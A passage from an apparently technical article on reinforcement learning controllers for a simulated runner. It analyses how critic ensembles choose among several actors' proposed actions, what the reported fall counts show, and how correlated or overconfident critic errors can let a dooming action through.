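A stochastic policy gives a different action each time the controller samples it, so one network can propose all the candidate actions. Lin and colleagues trained such a policy only to imitate recorded behaviour and relied on a separately trained critic for all improvement. On the two-cube task, the policy alone succeeded in about 7% of trials. Picking at random from 32 samples gave the same result, so drawing more samples did not help by itself. When a critic picked the better of two samples, success rose to 69%, and with four samples it reached 77%.

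With 32 samples it fell back to 62%. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to odd actions that appear in larger samples and receive inflated scores. The large initial jump is also no reason to expect a similar gain for a runner, because a critic has far more room to improve on a policy that only imitates mediocre recordings than on ten actors that have each already trained for distance.

DDPG's actors are deterministic, so sampling from one of them means adding noise to its output. Jain and colleagues tried this and found that in high-dimensional action spaces, the noise seldom produces a much better proposal. This is plausible because if clearing a ball requires ten muscles each to change in a particular direction, random noise gets all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. Wang and colleagues draw as many as 1,024 samples per decision, but from a policy made of several bell curves,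 so the samples can come from distinct groups of good actions.

### What the candidate set leaves out

Whatever its source, the candidate set puts a floor under the failure rate. Call a state critical if the runner can still avoid a fall but at least one actor proposes a dooming action. Let c be the coverage, the share of critical states in which at least one candidate is safe. Let e be the share of those covered states in which the critics nevertheless choose a dooming action. The controller then dooms the runner in a share of critical states equal to

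(1 − c) + c × e

If no actor proposes a safe action in 2% of critical states, c is 0.98, and the failure rate is 2% even with perfect critics (e = 0). If the critics also err in 5% of the covered states, the failure rate rises to 6.9%. If each critical state has a 2% chance of having no safe candidate, a runner that meets five of them in a run has a 9.6% chance of meeting at least one with no safe candidate.

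More actors raise the coverage only if they fail in different states. Suppose each actor proposes a dooming action in 20% of critical states. If their failures were independent, three actors would all fail in 0.8% of those states, and ten would all fail in about one in ten million. But real actors share a simulator, a reward and usually an algorithm, so some states are likely to be hard for all of them. A likely case in 2017 was a second ball close behind the first, because the state described only the next ball. Adding more such actors doesn't help in states that all of them get wrong. Lin and colleagues also name coverage as the main limitation of their method.

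Jain and colleagues try to improve coverage on purpose instead of relying on luck between runs. They train their actors in sequence, and each new one learns from an altered copy of the critic's landscape:

Ψ(s, a) = max{ Q(s, a), best Q-value among the earlier actors' proposals }

The formula raises the score of every action rated below the best existing proposal to that proposal's score. This removes minor peaks, so only actions that the critic rates above every existing proposal stand out. Where the scores are all equal, an actor has no gradient to follow, so Jain and colleagues train another network to approximate the altered scores smoothly. With about three proposals per decision, their method outperformed both sampling around one actor and an ordinary ensemble. It should help most in the states that matter here, where every existing proposal would be catastrophic for the runner and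 the critic scores them all low. The raised scores are then low too, and a safe action that the critic rates correctly still scores well above them.

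## How much of the drop in falls is due to the critics

Huang and colleagues tested three controllers in the Learning to Run simulator, running each one 100 times. The first was a single DDPG actor. The second had ten actors and used one critic to choose among their proposed actions. The third also had ten actors but chose by the average of ten critics' scores.

| Controller | Falls in 100 runs | Average reward | Best reward |
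|---|---|---|---|
| One actor, no critic | 25 | 32.08 | 41.42 |
| Ten actors, one critic | 7 | 37.76 | 41.44 |
| Ten actors, ten critics | 4 | 39.26 | 41.95 |

A "fall" in this table is any run with a reward below 30, or roughly 30 metres. That would include a runner that stayed upright but was very slow, and it leaves out falls after that distance. The fastest runs covered about 41 metres in ten seconds, and at that pace a runner passes 30 metres after a little over seven seconds.

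### What 100 runs can show

The drop from 25 falls to 7 is too large to attribute to chance. If the two controllers had the same underlying fall rate, a gap this large would occur in about one in a thousand experiments. The true size of the reduction is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 28 percentage points.

The drop from 7 falls to 4 could easily be chance. Two identical controllers with 11 falls between them would split those falls at least this unevenly more than half the time. Huang and colleagues don't say whether all three controllers ran on the same random courses, which would allow a sharper test. Even then, the evidence would be weak. In the most favourable case, the ten-critic controller fell only on courses where the one-critic controller also fell, so their results differed on just three courses. All three differences would favour the same controller by chance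 one time in four. An experimenter would need about 900 runs per controller to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 7% to 4%.

The average reward was 1.5 metres higher with ten critics than with one, but this is also weak evidence. Huang and colleagues give no measure of spread, but we can estimate it roughly from their table. Suppose that using ten actors instead of one changed neither the average distance of successful runs nor that of failed runs. The first two rows then imply averages of about 40 metres for a success and 8 for a fall. Three fewer falls would then account for about 0.9 of the 1.5 metres, and the standard error of the difference would be about one metre.

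Huang and colleagues also conclude that their method makes the skeleton run faster. The best reward rose by only half a metre, or 1.3%, so most of the improvement in the average reward probably came from avoiding bad runs.

Luck in training is another source of doubt, and more runs of the same networks would not remove it. Such runs show how much results vary between courses, but not how much they vary between separately trained networks, which can be a lot. Adam Stelmaszczyk and Piotr Jarosik, two of the 2017 competitors in the collection by Kidziński and colleagues, found that separate training runs often produced very different controllers, some of them stuck early at a poor level. They started five to ten runs at a time and stopped the unpromising ones. They used PPO, but a DDPG actor can get stuck too, so the lone actor with 25 falls may have come from an unlucky training run.

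### The missing controls

Going from one actor to ten with a critic adds both nine actors and a way of choosing among all ten. Separating their effects requires testing controllers that use the same ten actors without a critic, and Huang and colleagues report no such tests.

The simplest baseline would use the best single actor throughout. If the ten actors' fall rates ranged from 5% to 40%, this baseline would do as well as the controller with one critic. The experimenter would have to identify the best actor on separate courses, because an actor can have few falls by luck. If all ten actors had a true fall rate of 25%, the luckiest would still fall in only about 18 of 100 runs.

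Researchers usually report either the last policy of a training run or the one that did best in periodic tests. Echevarrieta (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that on standard control tasks both could fall considerably short of the best policy the run had visited. Wu and colleagues keep one actor, chosen by its critic scores over a batch of stored states. Comparing that actor with step-by-step choice would show whether the critics need to run at inference time.

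*Online Weighted Q-Ensembles for Reduced Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcia and Caarls, 2022) did include the best single agent as a baseline. It built on Huang and colleagues' method, still using DDPG, and compared a plain average of the critics' scores with a weighted average that counts critics with large prediction errors less. With three well-tuned actor-critic pairs, the choice of average made no significant difference. With one well-tuned pair and three bad ones, the ensemble using the plain average failed to learn HalfCheetah, while the one using the weighted average performed about as well as a single well-tuned agent.

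In that experiment the critics protected the controller from bad actor-critic pairs, but the controller performed no better than its best pair. With one good pair and seven bad ones, the critics failed to identify the good actor, and the controller chose its proposals no more often than the others'. However, all the pairs learned from shared data, and HalfCheetah runs do not end when the body topples, so the experiment gives no count of falls.

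Another control would pick one of the ten proposals at random at every decision. This would show whether mixing the actors helps or hurts by itself, and any improvement over it would be due to the critics' ranking. The remaining control would execute the average of the ten actions. Later work includes versions of both.

### Averaging actions without a critic

The sixth-placed team of 2018, jbr, cut falls about as sharply as Huang and colleagues had, without running a critic at inference time. The team reports in the 2018 collection by Kidziński and colleagues that a single network fell in 21% of 100 test runs and scored 9098 on average, while a controller that averaged the outputs of four networks fell in 2% and scored 9847. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in falls is 11 to 27 percentage points, almost the same as for the drop from 25 to 7 in 2017.

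Some of the improvement may come from longer training rather than from averaging. The single network had trained for 20 hours. The team then spent another 10 hours producing ten networks, with a method that repeatedly raises the learning rate and lets it decay, and selected four of them by grid search. The team gives no result for the best of the ten networks alone. Reshaping the reward, another change to training, had already lowered the fall rate from 36% to 21%.

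The grid search may also have made the fall rate look lower than it is. There are 210 ways to choose four networks out of ten, and if the team compared them on the same 100 runs that it reports, luck probably contributed to the winning combination's result. A controller with a true fall rate of 5% has a 12% chance of falling twice or less in 100 runs, so a search over many combinations could easily make 5% look like 2%, but it could not make 21% look like 2%. The team also averaged 9865 in the organisers' own ten trials, which is too high for any of those runs to have ended more than a second and a half early.

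Averaging actions suited the 2018 task better than the 2017 one, because a body walking without obstacles seldom has two good actions whose average is bad. The four networks also came from one continuous training process, so they probably proposed similar actions.

Januszewski, Olko and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Control with Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, directly compared averaging actions with letting the critics choose one. Their algorithm, ED2, trains five actors, each with its own critics, on shared data. They used four standard MuJoCo tasks, which simulate a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. At test time, ED2 either averaged the five actions or applied Huang and colleagues' selection rule.

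Januszewski and colleagues describe the results as similar in the main text, but in the appendix, where they plot them, they describe critic choice as worse on the four standard tasks. Critic choice did better on two extra tasks in which the humanoid had to find and reach a marked region. One of these tasks had two marked regions, and averaging a step towards one with a step towards the other may lead to neither. The comparison is limited because they trained the critic-choice version only seven times, compared with 30 times for the averaging version.

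Tested alone, a single actor from ED2's ensemble performed about as well as the ordinary single agent that ED2 extends, and its results were even less stable. Much of ED2's advantage therefore came from combining actors at test time, which needed no critic. On the humanoid, the averaged controller's returns varied by about 1% between test runs at the end of training, compared with up to 11% for the rival methods. In this task a fall ends the episode early, so the narrow spread suggests that falls were rare, although the paper reports only returns.

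The lone actor was the first of the five, so this is still not a comparison with the best single actor. It may also have been an unusually weak baseline. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) reports that agents that share training data are often individually worse than an agent trained alone, and that combining them at test time often recovers the lost performance. Huang and colleagues trained their pairs separately, so their lone actor did not have this disadvantage.

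### Critic choice in the 2018 competition

Two of the top four teams in 2018 used critics to choose actions, but we can learn little about falls from their results because their controllers hardly fell. Third-placed Jolly Roger gained an average of 11 points per course from all its final refinements together. Summed over the team's 64 test courses, that is about a seventh of the roughly 5000 points lost in a single fall halfway through a run. The team left a careful test of each component to future work.

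Mattias Ljungström's fourth-placed runner still fell in some situations after 22,000 training episodes, even though its eight critics chose among the candidate actions. It averaged 9888 over 60 test courses. Ljungström then collected more experience on the courses with the worst scores and trained on them for another 9000 episodes, which raised the average to 9930. About 4000 more episodes, with the same number of turns as in the competition, raised it to 9939, and the runner also averaged 9939 in the organisers' ten trials. The total gain over 60 runs was again smaller than the points lost in one fall halfway through a run. Still, more training on hard cases fixed failures that choosing actions with critics had not prevented.

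The second-place team, NNAISENSE, used no ensemble. One PPO network controlled the first 100 steps and another the remaining 900. Its better controller averaged 9954.5 with a standard deviation of 6.7, so it cannot have fallen in the tests. Training took about 130,000 processor-hours, while jbr needed 30 hours on two rented machines. With enough training, then, an actor can become reliable without critics, at least on ground without obstacles. Choosing among several actors helps most when each still fails often, as Huang and colleagues' lone actor did.

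### Critic choice against random choice

Lin and colleagues ran the control that most directly isolates the critic's effect. They kept their imitation-trained actor and replaced the critic's choice with a random draw. The table compares the result on the two-cube task with the results for two critics. IQL learns values without querying actions outside the recordings, and a "transitive" critic estimates the value of a long route from its shorter parts.

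| How the controller chooses | Candidates | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No choice | 1 | 7.2% |
| At random | 32 | 6.7% |
| IQL critic | 2 | 69.3% |
| IQL critic | 4 | 77.1% |
| IQL critic | 32 | 62.4% |
| Transitive critic | 2 | 19.5% |
| Transitive critic | 4 | 26.1% |
| Transitive critic | 32 | 11.2% |

Both critics chose from the same actor's proposals, so the gap between 77% and 26% with four candidates comes from how well each critic ranked the proposals.

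The random control is less informative than it looks because all 32 candidates are samples from one policy. Picking one of them at random is statistically the same as drawing a single sample, so the two success rates had to agree, apart from noise. By contrast, choosing at random among ten separately trained actors at every decision would create a controller unlike any of the ten, and its fall rate is hard to predict without running it.

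Another of Lin and colleagues' experiments is closer to DDPG, because the actor had already learned from the critic's scores before the critic began to choose among its proposals. On Puzzle-4x4, a task for a simulated robot arm, this actor succeeded in 32% of trials with one proposal, 64% with two and 72% with four. A critic can evidently still improve on an actor it helped to train.

The results for legged bodies are more mixed. For a humanoid in a maze, critic choice raised average success from 7% to 50%. But Lin and colleagues picked the number of candidates separately for each task, using the same five training runs they report, which favours their method. On four of the ten maze tasks with legged bodies, the best number was one, so critic choice gave no benefit. They report no random control for the mazes and do not count falls.

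*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) checks for a different confound in robot control. A controller that selects a short sequence of actions may do better simply because it executes consecutive actions from one coherent plan. One of the paper's baselines therefore also executes the first two actions of a single sequence, without choosing among several. Choosing among sequences still raised the success rate at every level of randomness tested. On seven tasks, a learned scorer achieved 82% of the improvement achieved by a scorer with access to the simulator's true state.

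A poor scorer can do worse than no scorer. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), the candidates were noisy copies of one action, and the scorer learned from pairs of actions labelled by which was better. On a task in which a robot slides a plate, a scorer trained on 500 pairs did worse than a single noisy action, even with only four candidates. A scorer trained on 2000 pairs beat the single action at every number of candidates tested. Comparing critics with a random control is therefore informative, because critics can do worse than the control and may be more likely to when there are many candidates.

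These experiments make it plausible that the critic's ranking caused much of the 2017 drop in falls, since extra candidates are of little use without a way to tell good ones from bad. The size of the effect does not carry over, because Huang and colleagues' lone actor already stayed above the 30-metre mark in 75% of runs. An arm can drop a cube and pick it up again, so a critic can help through many small improvements over a trial, whereas a runner's fall may depend on one decision out of 250. A critic that ranks actions well on average could still be wrong at that decision, and a success rate for moving cubes would not reveal the error.

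### The missing rerun

No one appears to have repeated the 2017 comparison with TD3, SAC or a newer algorithm and counted the falls. The ensemble methods tabulated in the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) combine their members' outputs by maximum, average, vote or random selection. Researchers usually test these methods on Atari games and standard simulated robots, and normally report total reward. Januszewski and colleagues' test of averaging is the nearest substitute, but it has no obstacles or fall counts.

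A rerun would be practical. It would need ten trained actors and would test five controllers on the same set of courses: the best single actor, a random choice, the average action, one critic and ten critics. The fifth-placed team of 2018 measured about 0.22 seconds of computing per simulated step. At that speed, 900 full-length runs would take 55 hours on one processor core, or a little over an hour with 50 simulators in parallel, the number that jbr used for training.

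## When a critic ensemble misjudges a dangerous action

Huang and colleagues' controller still fell in 4 of 100 runs when ten critics chose among ten actors' proposals. In some of those runs, every actor may have proposed an action that made a fall unavoidable, so no ranking could have helped. In others, the critics may have given such an action a higher average score than a safe one. A dangerous action can score highest because the critics' training data contain nothing like it, because picking the highest score favours overestimates, or because the critics all learned the same mistake.

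### Actions unlike the training data

A critic scores any state and action, however far they are from its training data. Outside that data, the score depends on how the network extrapolates. Training corrects errors only on the steps in the replay buffer, so overestimates elsewhere stay uncorrected.

In Huang and colleagues' controller, each critic scores ten actions per state. Nine come from actors that trained on other data, and the tenth comes from the actor that trained with the critic. That actor's updates moved it towards whatever the critic overrated. Lin and colleagues measured this drift in controllers that learn from a fixed set of recordings. They marked out a region meant to hold 95% of an imitating actor's actions. The imitating actor put 6.8% of its actions outside the region, while two actors trained with a critic's help put 16.8% and 31.3% outside, and the critics tended to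 favour those outlying actions. A DDPG runner should drift less, because it tries out the overrated actions and its critic then learns from the result. Averaging ten critics' scores reduces any bias left in that one critic's score to a tenth of what it would be if the critic were used alone.

Some critics extrapolate much better than others. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh, 2026) used a toy problem with a simple formula for the true value of every action. The task is to move a point towards a goal on a plane. The training data contain only short moves, but many of the 256 candidates are longer. A pair of critics trained with the Bellman equation chose a move longer than any in the data only 1% of the time. A contrastive critic, which learns to recognise the goals that an action leads to, did so 94% of the time, and its choices were worse on average than random ones. The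 first result is encouraging for DDPG's critics, which also learn from the Bellman equation, but the value in this problem changes smoothly with the length of the move. A runner's value drops abruptly at the height where its toe catches the ball, which a network that extends a smooth trend would miss.

Adding critics does not make up for missing data. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that when the recorded data came only from experts, their ensembles could need an extra penalty on actions outside that data. They believe this is because an ensemble cannot judge bad actions accurately if the data contain none. Huang and colleagues' critics did not lack examples of bad actions. Two million stored steps amount to 8000 full-length runs, so a runner that fell as often as their single actor would have left about 2000 falls in the buffer.

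### The highest of several noisy scores

Suppose ten candidates have the same true value, and a critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the ten exceeds the true value by about 1.54σ on average. The average excess is 2.07σ for the highest of 32 and about 3.2σ for the highest of 1024.

If the true values really are equal, the excess does no harm, because any choice is as good as another. The harm comes when an error lifts a bad candidate above a good one, and a larger candidate set gives more chances for that. Singh considers a region of bad actions that the critic wrongly scores above everything else. If each candidate has probability p of landing in the region, a set of K candidates contains at least one such action with probability

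1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1%, the probability that at least one candidate hits the region is 9.6% for 10 candidates, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1024. The formula applies to independent samples from one policy. Ten deterministic trained actors propose at most ten different actions for a given state, so searching longer does not add chances to hit the region.

In a drawer-opening task from *Goodhart in the Planner*, a single noisy action earned an average return of 755. Choosing among 16 or more with a poorly trained scorer lowered the return to about 530, while a perfect scorer would have reached 898. This kind of failure is hard to predict from a scorer's accuracy on ordinary pairs of actions, because an intensive search selects the few actions with the highest scores. In the same work, a scorer that used camera images ranked unseen pairs almost as well as one that used the simulator's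 state, with accuracies of 0.87 and 0.88, but under such a search the return was 283 with the camera-based scorer and 504 with the other.

Larger candidate sets do not always hurt. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), success on four simulated robot tasks rose with the number of candidates up to 32, although 32 did only slightly better than 8 or 16. The quality of the actor seems to matter too. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) tested a robot policy at three successive stages of training. Letting a critic choose among eight proposals raised the first version almost to the level of the second, but it made the second and third versions worse. One possible reason is that a good policy's proposals differ little in true value, so the critic's errors determine more of the choices. However, the team also sampled at a raised temperature, which makes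 proposals more random, and this may have hurt the later policies more.

### Critics that share their mistakes

Averaging removes error only to the extent that the critics err differently. Suppose each critic's error has standard deviation σ and the errors of any two critics have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean of K scores is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If the errors of ten critics are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their mean error is 0.32σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single critic's error. If each pair of critics has an error correlation of 0.5, it is 0.74σ, and adding more critics can't lower it below 0.71σ. Averaging ten such critics therefore reduces the standard deviation less than averaging two independent ones would.

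The table below applies this to a choice between two actions. After the safe action, the runner never falls, which is worth 25 units on the scale used earlier. After the dooming action, it eventually falls. The table assumes that a single critic's score has a standard error of 3 units and that errors on the two actions are independent. The 3-unit figure is invented, because Huang and colleagues don't report the size of their critics' errors or the correlation between them.

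| Time until the fall | Difference in true value | Wrong choice, one critic | Wrong choice, ten critics, ρ = 0.5 | Wrong choice, ten critics, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 20.4 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 s | 9.0 | 1.7% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 2 s | 3.2 | 22% | 15% | 0.8% |
| 4 s | 0.4 | 46% | 45% | 38% |

When a fall is two seconds away, a single critic chooses the wrong action more than a fifth of the time. Averaging ten independent critics would nearly eliminate these mistakes, but most of that benefit is lost if the critics' errors are correlated. The formula also covers only random error. If all ten critics overrate an action by the same 5 units, their mean overrates it by 5 units too.

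Critics can share errors for several reasons. Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*, concede that a shared replay buffer correlates the errors and so reduces the effective size of an ensemble. Shared training targets can do more harm. Many algorithms compute one cautious target from the whole ensemble, such as the lowest score or the mean minus the standard deviation, and train every critic towards it. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove, for idealised, infinitely wide networks, that this can make the final estimates too optimistic. When each critic has its own target, its errors propagate separately through the Bellman updates. The algorithm subtracts the spread between critics only at the end, so the spread can never raise the estimate. With a shared target, the algorithm subtracts the spread before the updates, and lowering a network's value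 in one place can raise its value in another. In 221 of 1000 small random problems, a supposedly cautious estimate was higher than the plain one.

The effect also appeared in full-sized tests, where Ghasemipour and colleagues trained controllers from recordings of simulated robots. With four critics, a shared minimum did about as well as independent targets on standard running and hopping tasks. With 64 critics, its performance dropped sharply on 7 of 12 datasets, while independent targets stayed stable. In mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross, neither form of shared target solved the task. Ensembles of heads on a common network, the design Zheng's team used in 2017, were also unreliable in the mazes and failed with most settings. These experiments used the ensemble to train an actor instead of choosing among proposals, so they are only indirect evidence about a veto. Still, they support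 Huang and colleagues' choice of separate runs, with no shared buffer, targets or layers, despite the extra computation. Their critics shared only the simulator, the reward and the algorithm, but these can still cause some shared errors, such as overlooking a second ball that the state left out.

### Mean, minimum and mean minus spread

A controller can also combine the scores more cautiously. The minimum counts only the lowest score. A lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple λ of the spread, usually the standard deviation, from the mean:

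mean − λ × spread

The following table compares the rules on three candidates in one state, with invented scores from four critics and λ set to 1.

| Candidate | True value | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar short stride | 20 | 20, 21, 19, 20 | 20.0 | 19 | 19.3 |
| B: dooming stride that one critic overrates | 8 | 9, 8, 10, 61 | 22.0 | 8 | −0.5 |
| C: good but unfamiliar high step | 24 | 25, 17, 24, 20 | 21.5 | 17 | 18.3 |

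Choosing by the mean selects B, which makes a fall inevitable. Both cautious rules reject B, but they also reject C, the best action, and select A. Here the runner loses only a little speed, but in a state where an unfamiliar action is the only safe one, rejecting it could cause a fall.

Several changes might avoid the dilemma. With λ between about 0.03 and 0.6, the lower confidence bound rejects B and selects C. The median also selects C, though it would fail if more than half of the critics overrated B. Capping the scores helps too. If the highest possible return is 25, the controller can treat the score of 61 as 25, which lowers B's mean to 13. The controller could also use one rule to veto actions and another to select among the rest. With a threshold of 15, the minimum rejects B and allows A and C, and C then has the higher mean.

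When no critic is badly wrong, the minimum score is a less reliable guide than the mean. If the critics' errors are independent and equally large for every action, the minimum of ten scores has a standard deviation of 0.59σ, against 0.32σ for the mean. The minimum also lies 1.54σ below the true value on average, so switching a veto from the mean to the minimum requires a lower threshold. The same choice between the lowest score and a more forgiving rule arises with critics trained to predict failure.

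Training with the minimum of a large critic ensemble can fail badly. When Werge and colleagues tried it with ten critics, a simulated four-legged robot earned a return of 1, compared with more than 4700 under their own method. On a simulated humanoid, the two methods did about equally well. The failure is only weak evidence against using the minimum at inference time, because during training the minimum enters every Bellman target, so each underestimate feeds into the next. A controller that uses already trained critics takes the minimum only once per decision.

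Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation, a method by Werge and colleagues, adjusts its level of caution during training. It scores an action by the critics' mean plus κ times the average difference between pairs of critics, so disagreement lowers the score when κ is negative and raises it when κ is positive. For the training targets, the algorithm raises κ slightly when most targets in a batch lie below the critics' current estimates, and lowers it when most lie above. It learns a separate κ for training the actor. On 10 of 14 simulated tasks, the method had a higher average final return than REDQ, which uses a fixed rule based on the minimum of two randomly chosen critics.

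Neither learned value of κ can simply be reused for a veto. The κ for the targets became negative, but the actor's κ stayed near zero or became positive, because optimism helps an actor explore. Both values also adapt to whole batches of mostly ordinary steps, in which falls are rare, so the resulting caution may not suit the one decision that makes a fall inevitable.

### A thousand candidates in GEM

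Wang and colleagues used a lower confidence bound at inference time, with far more candidates than any of the competition teams. GEM's score combines this bound with a support term, its measure of how common an action is in the recordings:

score = mean − λ × spread + w × support

On standard running and simple maze tasks, average performance rose with the number of candidates up to 1024 and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues kept 1024 candidates and removed one part of the score at a time. Without the support term, the controller more often executed actions that were rare in the recordings. Without the penalty for spread, the executed actions could be further from the clusters of recorded ones and performance could decline, even where the number of rare actions did not rise much. This is a reason to keep both terms, since an action that isn't rare in the recordings can still have an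 unreliable score.

GEM averaged 89.7 on the running and hopping tasks, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the method whose training it adapts. Part of that gain may come from GEM's different actor, and the results do not include a count of falls. The best multiplier λ also varied, from 1 on the running tasks to 3.5 in the ant mazes. Ghasemipour and colleagues mostly used 4 or 8 in similar mazes, though they were training an actor. A multiplier that works for one ensemble and task evidently can't be relied on for another.

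The support term can reject the action that a runner needs. If most recorded runners responded to a certain stumble with the wrong step and fell, the step that would have saved them is rare in the recordings, so the term counts against it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can limit performance when good actions are rare in the data.

### Disagreement as an alarm

The spread between critics' scores could also be used to warn a human operator. Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022) proposed this for their algorithm UA-DDPG in *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*. UA-DDPG trains several actors and critics and, like Huang and colleagues' controller, executes the best-scored proposal. Each critic predicts a range of possible returns instead of one number. The width of the range reflects uncertainty from chance in the environment, and the variance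 between critics reflects uncertainty from lack of experience. All the critics train towards the same average target, so their scores converge for steps that appear often in the buffer and may still differ for others.

During training, a UA-DDPG agent seeks out actions on which its critics disagree, because it has the most to learn from them. Kanazawa and colleagues argue that after deployment, unexpectedly high disagreement should raise a warning that the next action may be harmful. They did not test this warning; their experiments measured returns, which on a simulated hopper were up to 57% higher than plain DDPG's. Having several actors does not explain most of that gain, since versions with one and three actors performed about the same. They also tried picking an actor at random during training, either at every step or for a whole episode, but they report only that the results were mediocre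 and give no figures.

Correlated errors would weaken an alarm based on disagreement between critics, even as they made the ensemble's mean less accurate. If ten critics err independently, the typical spread between them is σ and the error of their mean is 0.32σ, so the spread gives ample warning. At a correlation of 0.5, the spread shrinks to 0.71σ while the error of the mean grows to 0.74σ. An operator who assumed independence would infer an error of 0.22σ from that spread, less than a third of the true figure. If all the critics overrate an action equally, the spread is zero and gives no warning.

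Disagreement also measures unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to danger. Critics trained on thousands of trips will all give a low score to a toe aimed at the ball, so the spread for that action is small. The high step in the table would set off the alarm even though it is the best action available, and in a new environment nearly every action might. The alarm can therefore flag actions whose scores deserve less trust, but it cannot replace the score, and someone must still decide what the controller should do next.

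### Critics compared with real outcomes

The direct way to check a critic is to reset a simulator to the same state several times, execute a different action each time and compare the outcomes with the critic's predictions. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) did this for a TD3 critic trained on ventilation control in a simulated four-zone office. A language model proposed 470 different settings of the dampers, valve and fan across 30 states. The simulator applied each setting for five minutes, and the trained TD3 actor then controlled the building until evening. The resulting return is the value the critic should predict for that setting.

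Over all 470 actions, the critic's scores and the true returns had a correlation of 0.9995. Within a single state, however, the critic ranked only 69% of action pairs correctly. It picked the best action in 7 of the 30 states, while random choice would have done so in about two. The correlation was high because returns differ much more between states than between actions in the same state. Knowing that one state is better than another doesn't help a controller choose among the actions available in its current state. The same caution applies to the accuracy checks by Lillicrap and colleagues, who compared predicted and actual returns over whole test episodes.

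A runner's critics may make fewer errors than the critic in this audit. About 77% of the proposed settings were unusually far from the TD3 controller's own behaviour, which may have made them hard to score, though Shioda and colleagues do not claim that this caused the errors. More importantly, the audit tested the critic on small differences and included nothing comparable to a fall, since five minutes of poor ventilation seldom matters much when a competent controller then takes over.

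Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, studied a language-model agent that performs household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as cleaning a plate and putting it away. Their critic estimates the probability of success from a state, so they compared two actions by scoring the states that followed. To find out which action was better, they let the agent finish the task three times after each. The critic ordered 57% of 195 pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 53%, little better than chance, on pairs with similar scores, and 71% on the quarter of pairs with the widest score gaps. It correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action led to success in all three runs and the other in none.

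The improvement from 57% to 11 of 12 overstates how much the critic's accuracy depends on the stakes. Three attempts give only a rough measure of success, so the action labeled better in many close pairs was probably worse, and even a perfect critic would have appeared to make mistakes. Such mislabeling is much less common in extreme pairs. With only 12 extreme pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the critic's accuracy on them runs from about 62% to almost 100%.

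Still, the agent succeeded in 70.4% of tasks when the critic chose among four proposed actions at every step, compared with 56.9% when the agent followed the majority of the four. The choice within most close pairs hardly affects the outcome, so a critic can get them wrong and still help a great deal if it is right about the rest.

### Are catastrophes the easy case?

If critics rank large differences better than small ones, falls should be among the easiest things for them to recognise. This fits the 2017 results. Falls came within a few frames of a trip, and the critics had many examples to learn from, so even a mediocre critic could have produced the drop from 25 falls to 7.

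The wider evidence is thinner. *RankQ* (2026) compared critics on a robot cube-stacking task. Two critics trained to give low scores to unfamiliar actions reliably ranked successful actions above random or very noisy ones, but less reliably above slightly noisy ones. A critic trained using the Bellman equation alone, as DDPG's critics are, had the lowest accuracy in every comparison. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a learned value ranked successful candidates above failed ones from the same state 54% of the time, barely better than chance, but only six states had both outcomes. Singh tried to check critics in two mazes, one for a four-legged robot and one for a humanoid, but the reference values were too unreliable to grade any critic.

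The argument also has a gap, because the bad actions that critics recognised most easily in *RankQ* were very different from the good ones, whereas a dooming action can be almost identical to a safe one. Two steps over a ball may differ by a couple of centimetres in toe height, yet one clears the ball and the other ends the run. The difference in value is then as large as it can be, but the critic's inputs are nearly identical. Neural networks tend to give similar inputs similar outputs, so a critic needs many examples from both sides of the boundary between safe and dooming actions to learn where the value drops. Catastrophes are probably easy for critics to recognise when the fall comes quickly, the training data contain many like it and the safe alternative is a clearly different movement. A step with the toe slightly too low meets only the first two conditions.

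## What happens when control passes between policies at every step

Each of Huang and colleagues' critics trained with one actor, so its Q-value estimates the return if that actor makes every later decision. But the controller chooses again 40 milliseconds later and may then execute a different actor's proposal, so even a correct Q-value can differ from the return the controller gets. If one actor starts a long stride and another takes over halfway through, the runner may be in a posture that the second actor never encountered in training.

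### Generalised policy improvement

Jain and colleagues proved that, with one exact critic, switching between actors does no worse than using only the actor trained with that critic. This is a case of the policy improvement theorem. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, a new policy cannot do worse in the long run if its actions always score at least as high as the old policy's under the old policy's Q-function. The theorem does not cover how the controller would compare with its other actors.

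Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theorem to a whole set of policies. They wanted to reuse old policies after a change of reward, and "successor features" are their method for recalculating the old Q-values. The extended theorem, generalised policy improvement, does not depend on that method, as *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out. Its rule scores each action by the highest Q-value that any critic gives it:

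π(s) = argmax maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a), over all actions a

If no critic's score is ever wrong by more than ε, for any action in any state, the resulting controller satisfies

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ*(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

Here Q^π is the true value of acting under the switching controller, and Qᵢ* is the true value of keeping actor i in control. If the critics are exact, the last term is zero, and the controller does at least as well as the best of its actors from every state.

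The proof for exact critics is short. Write M(s, a) for the highest of the critics' scores. Suppose the controller takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. It now executes the action with the highest M, and one of the actions it could have chosen is the one that actor i would have taken. So for every actor i,

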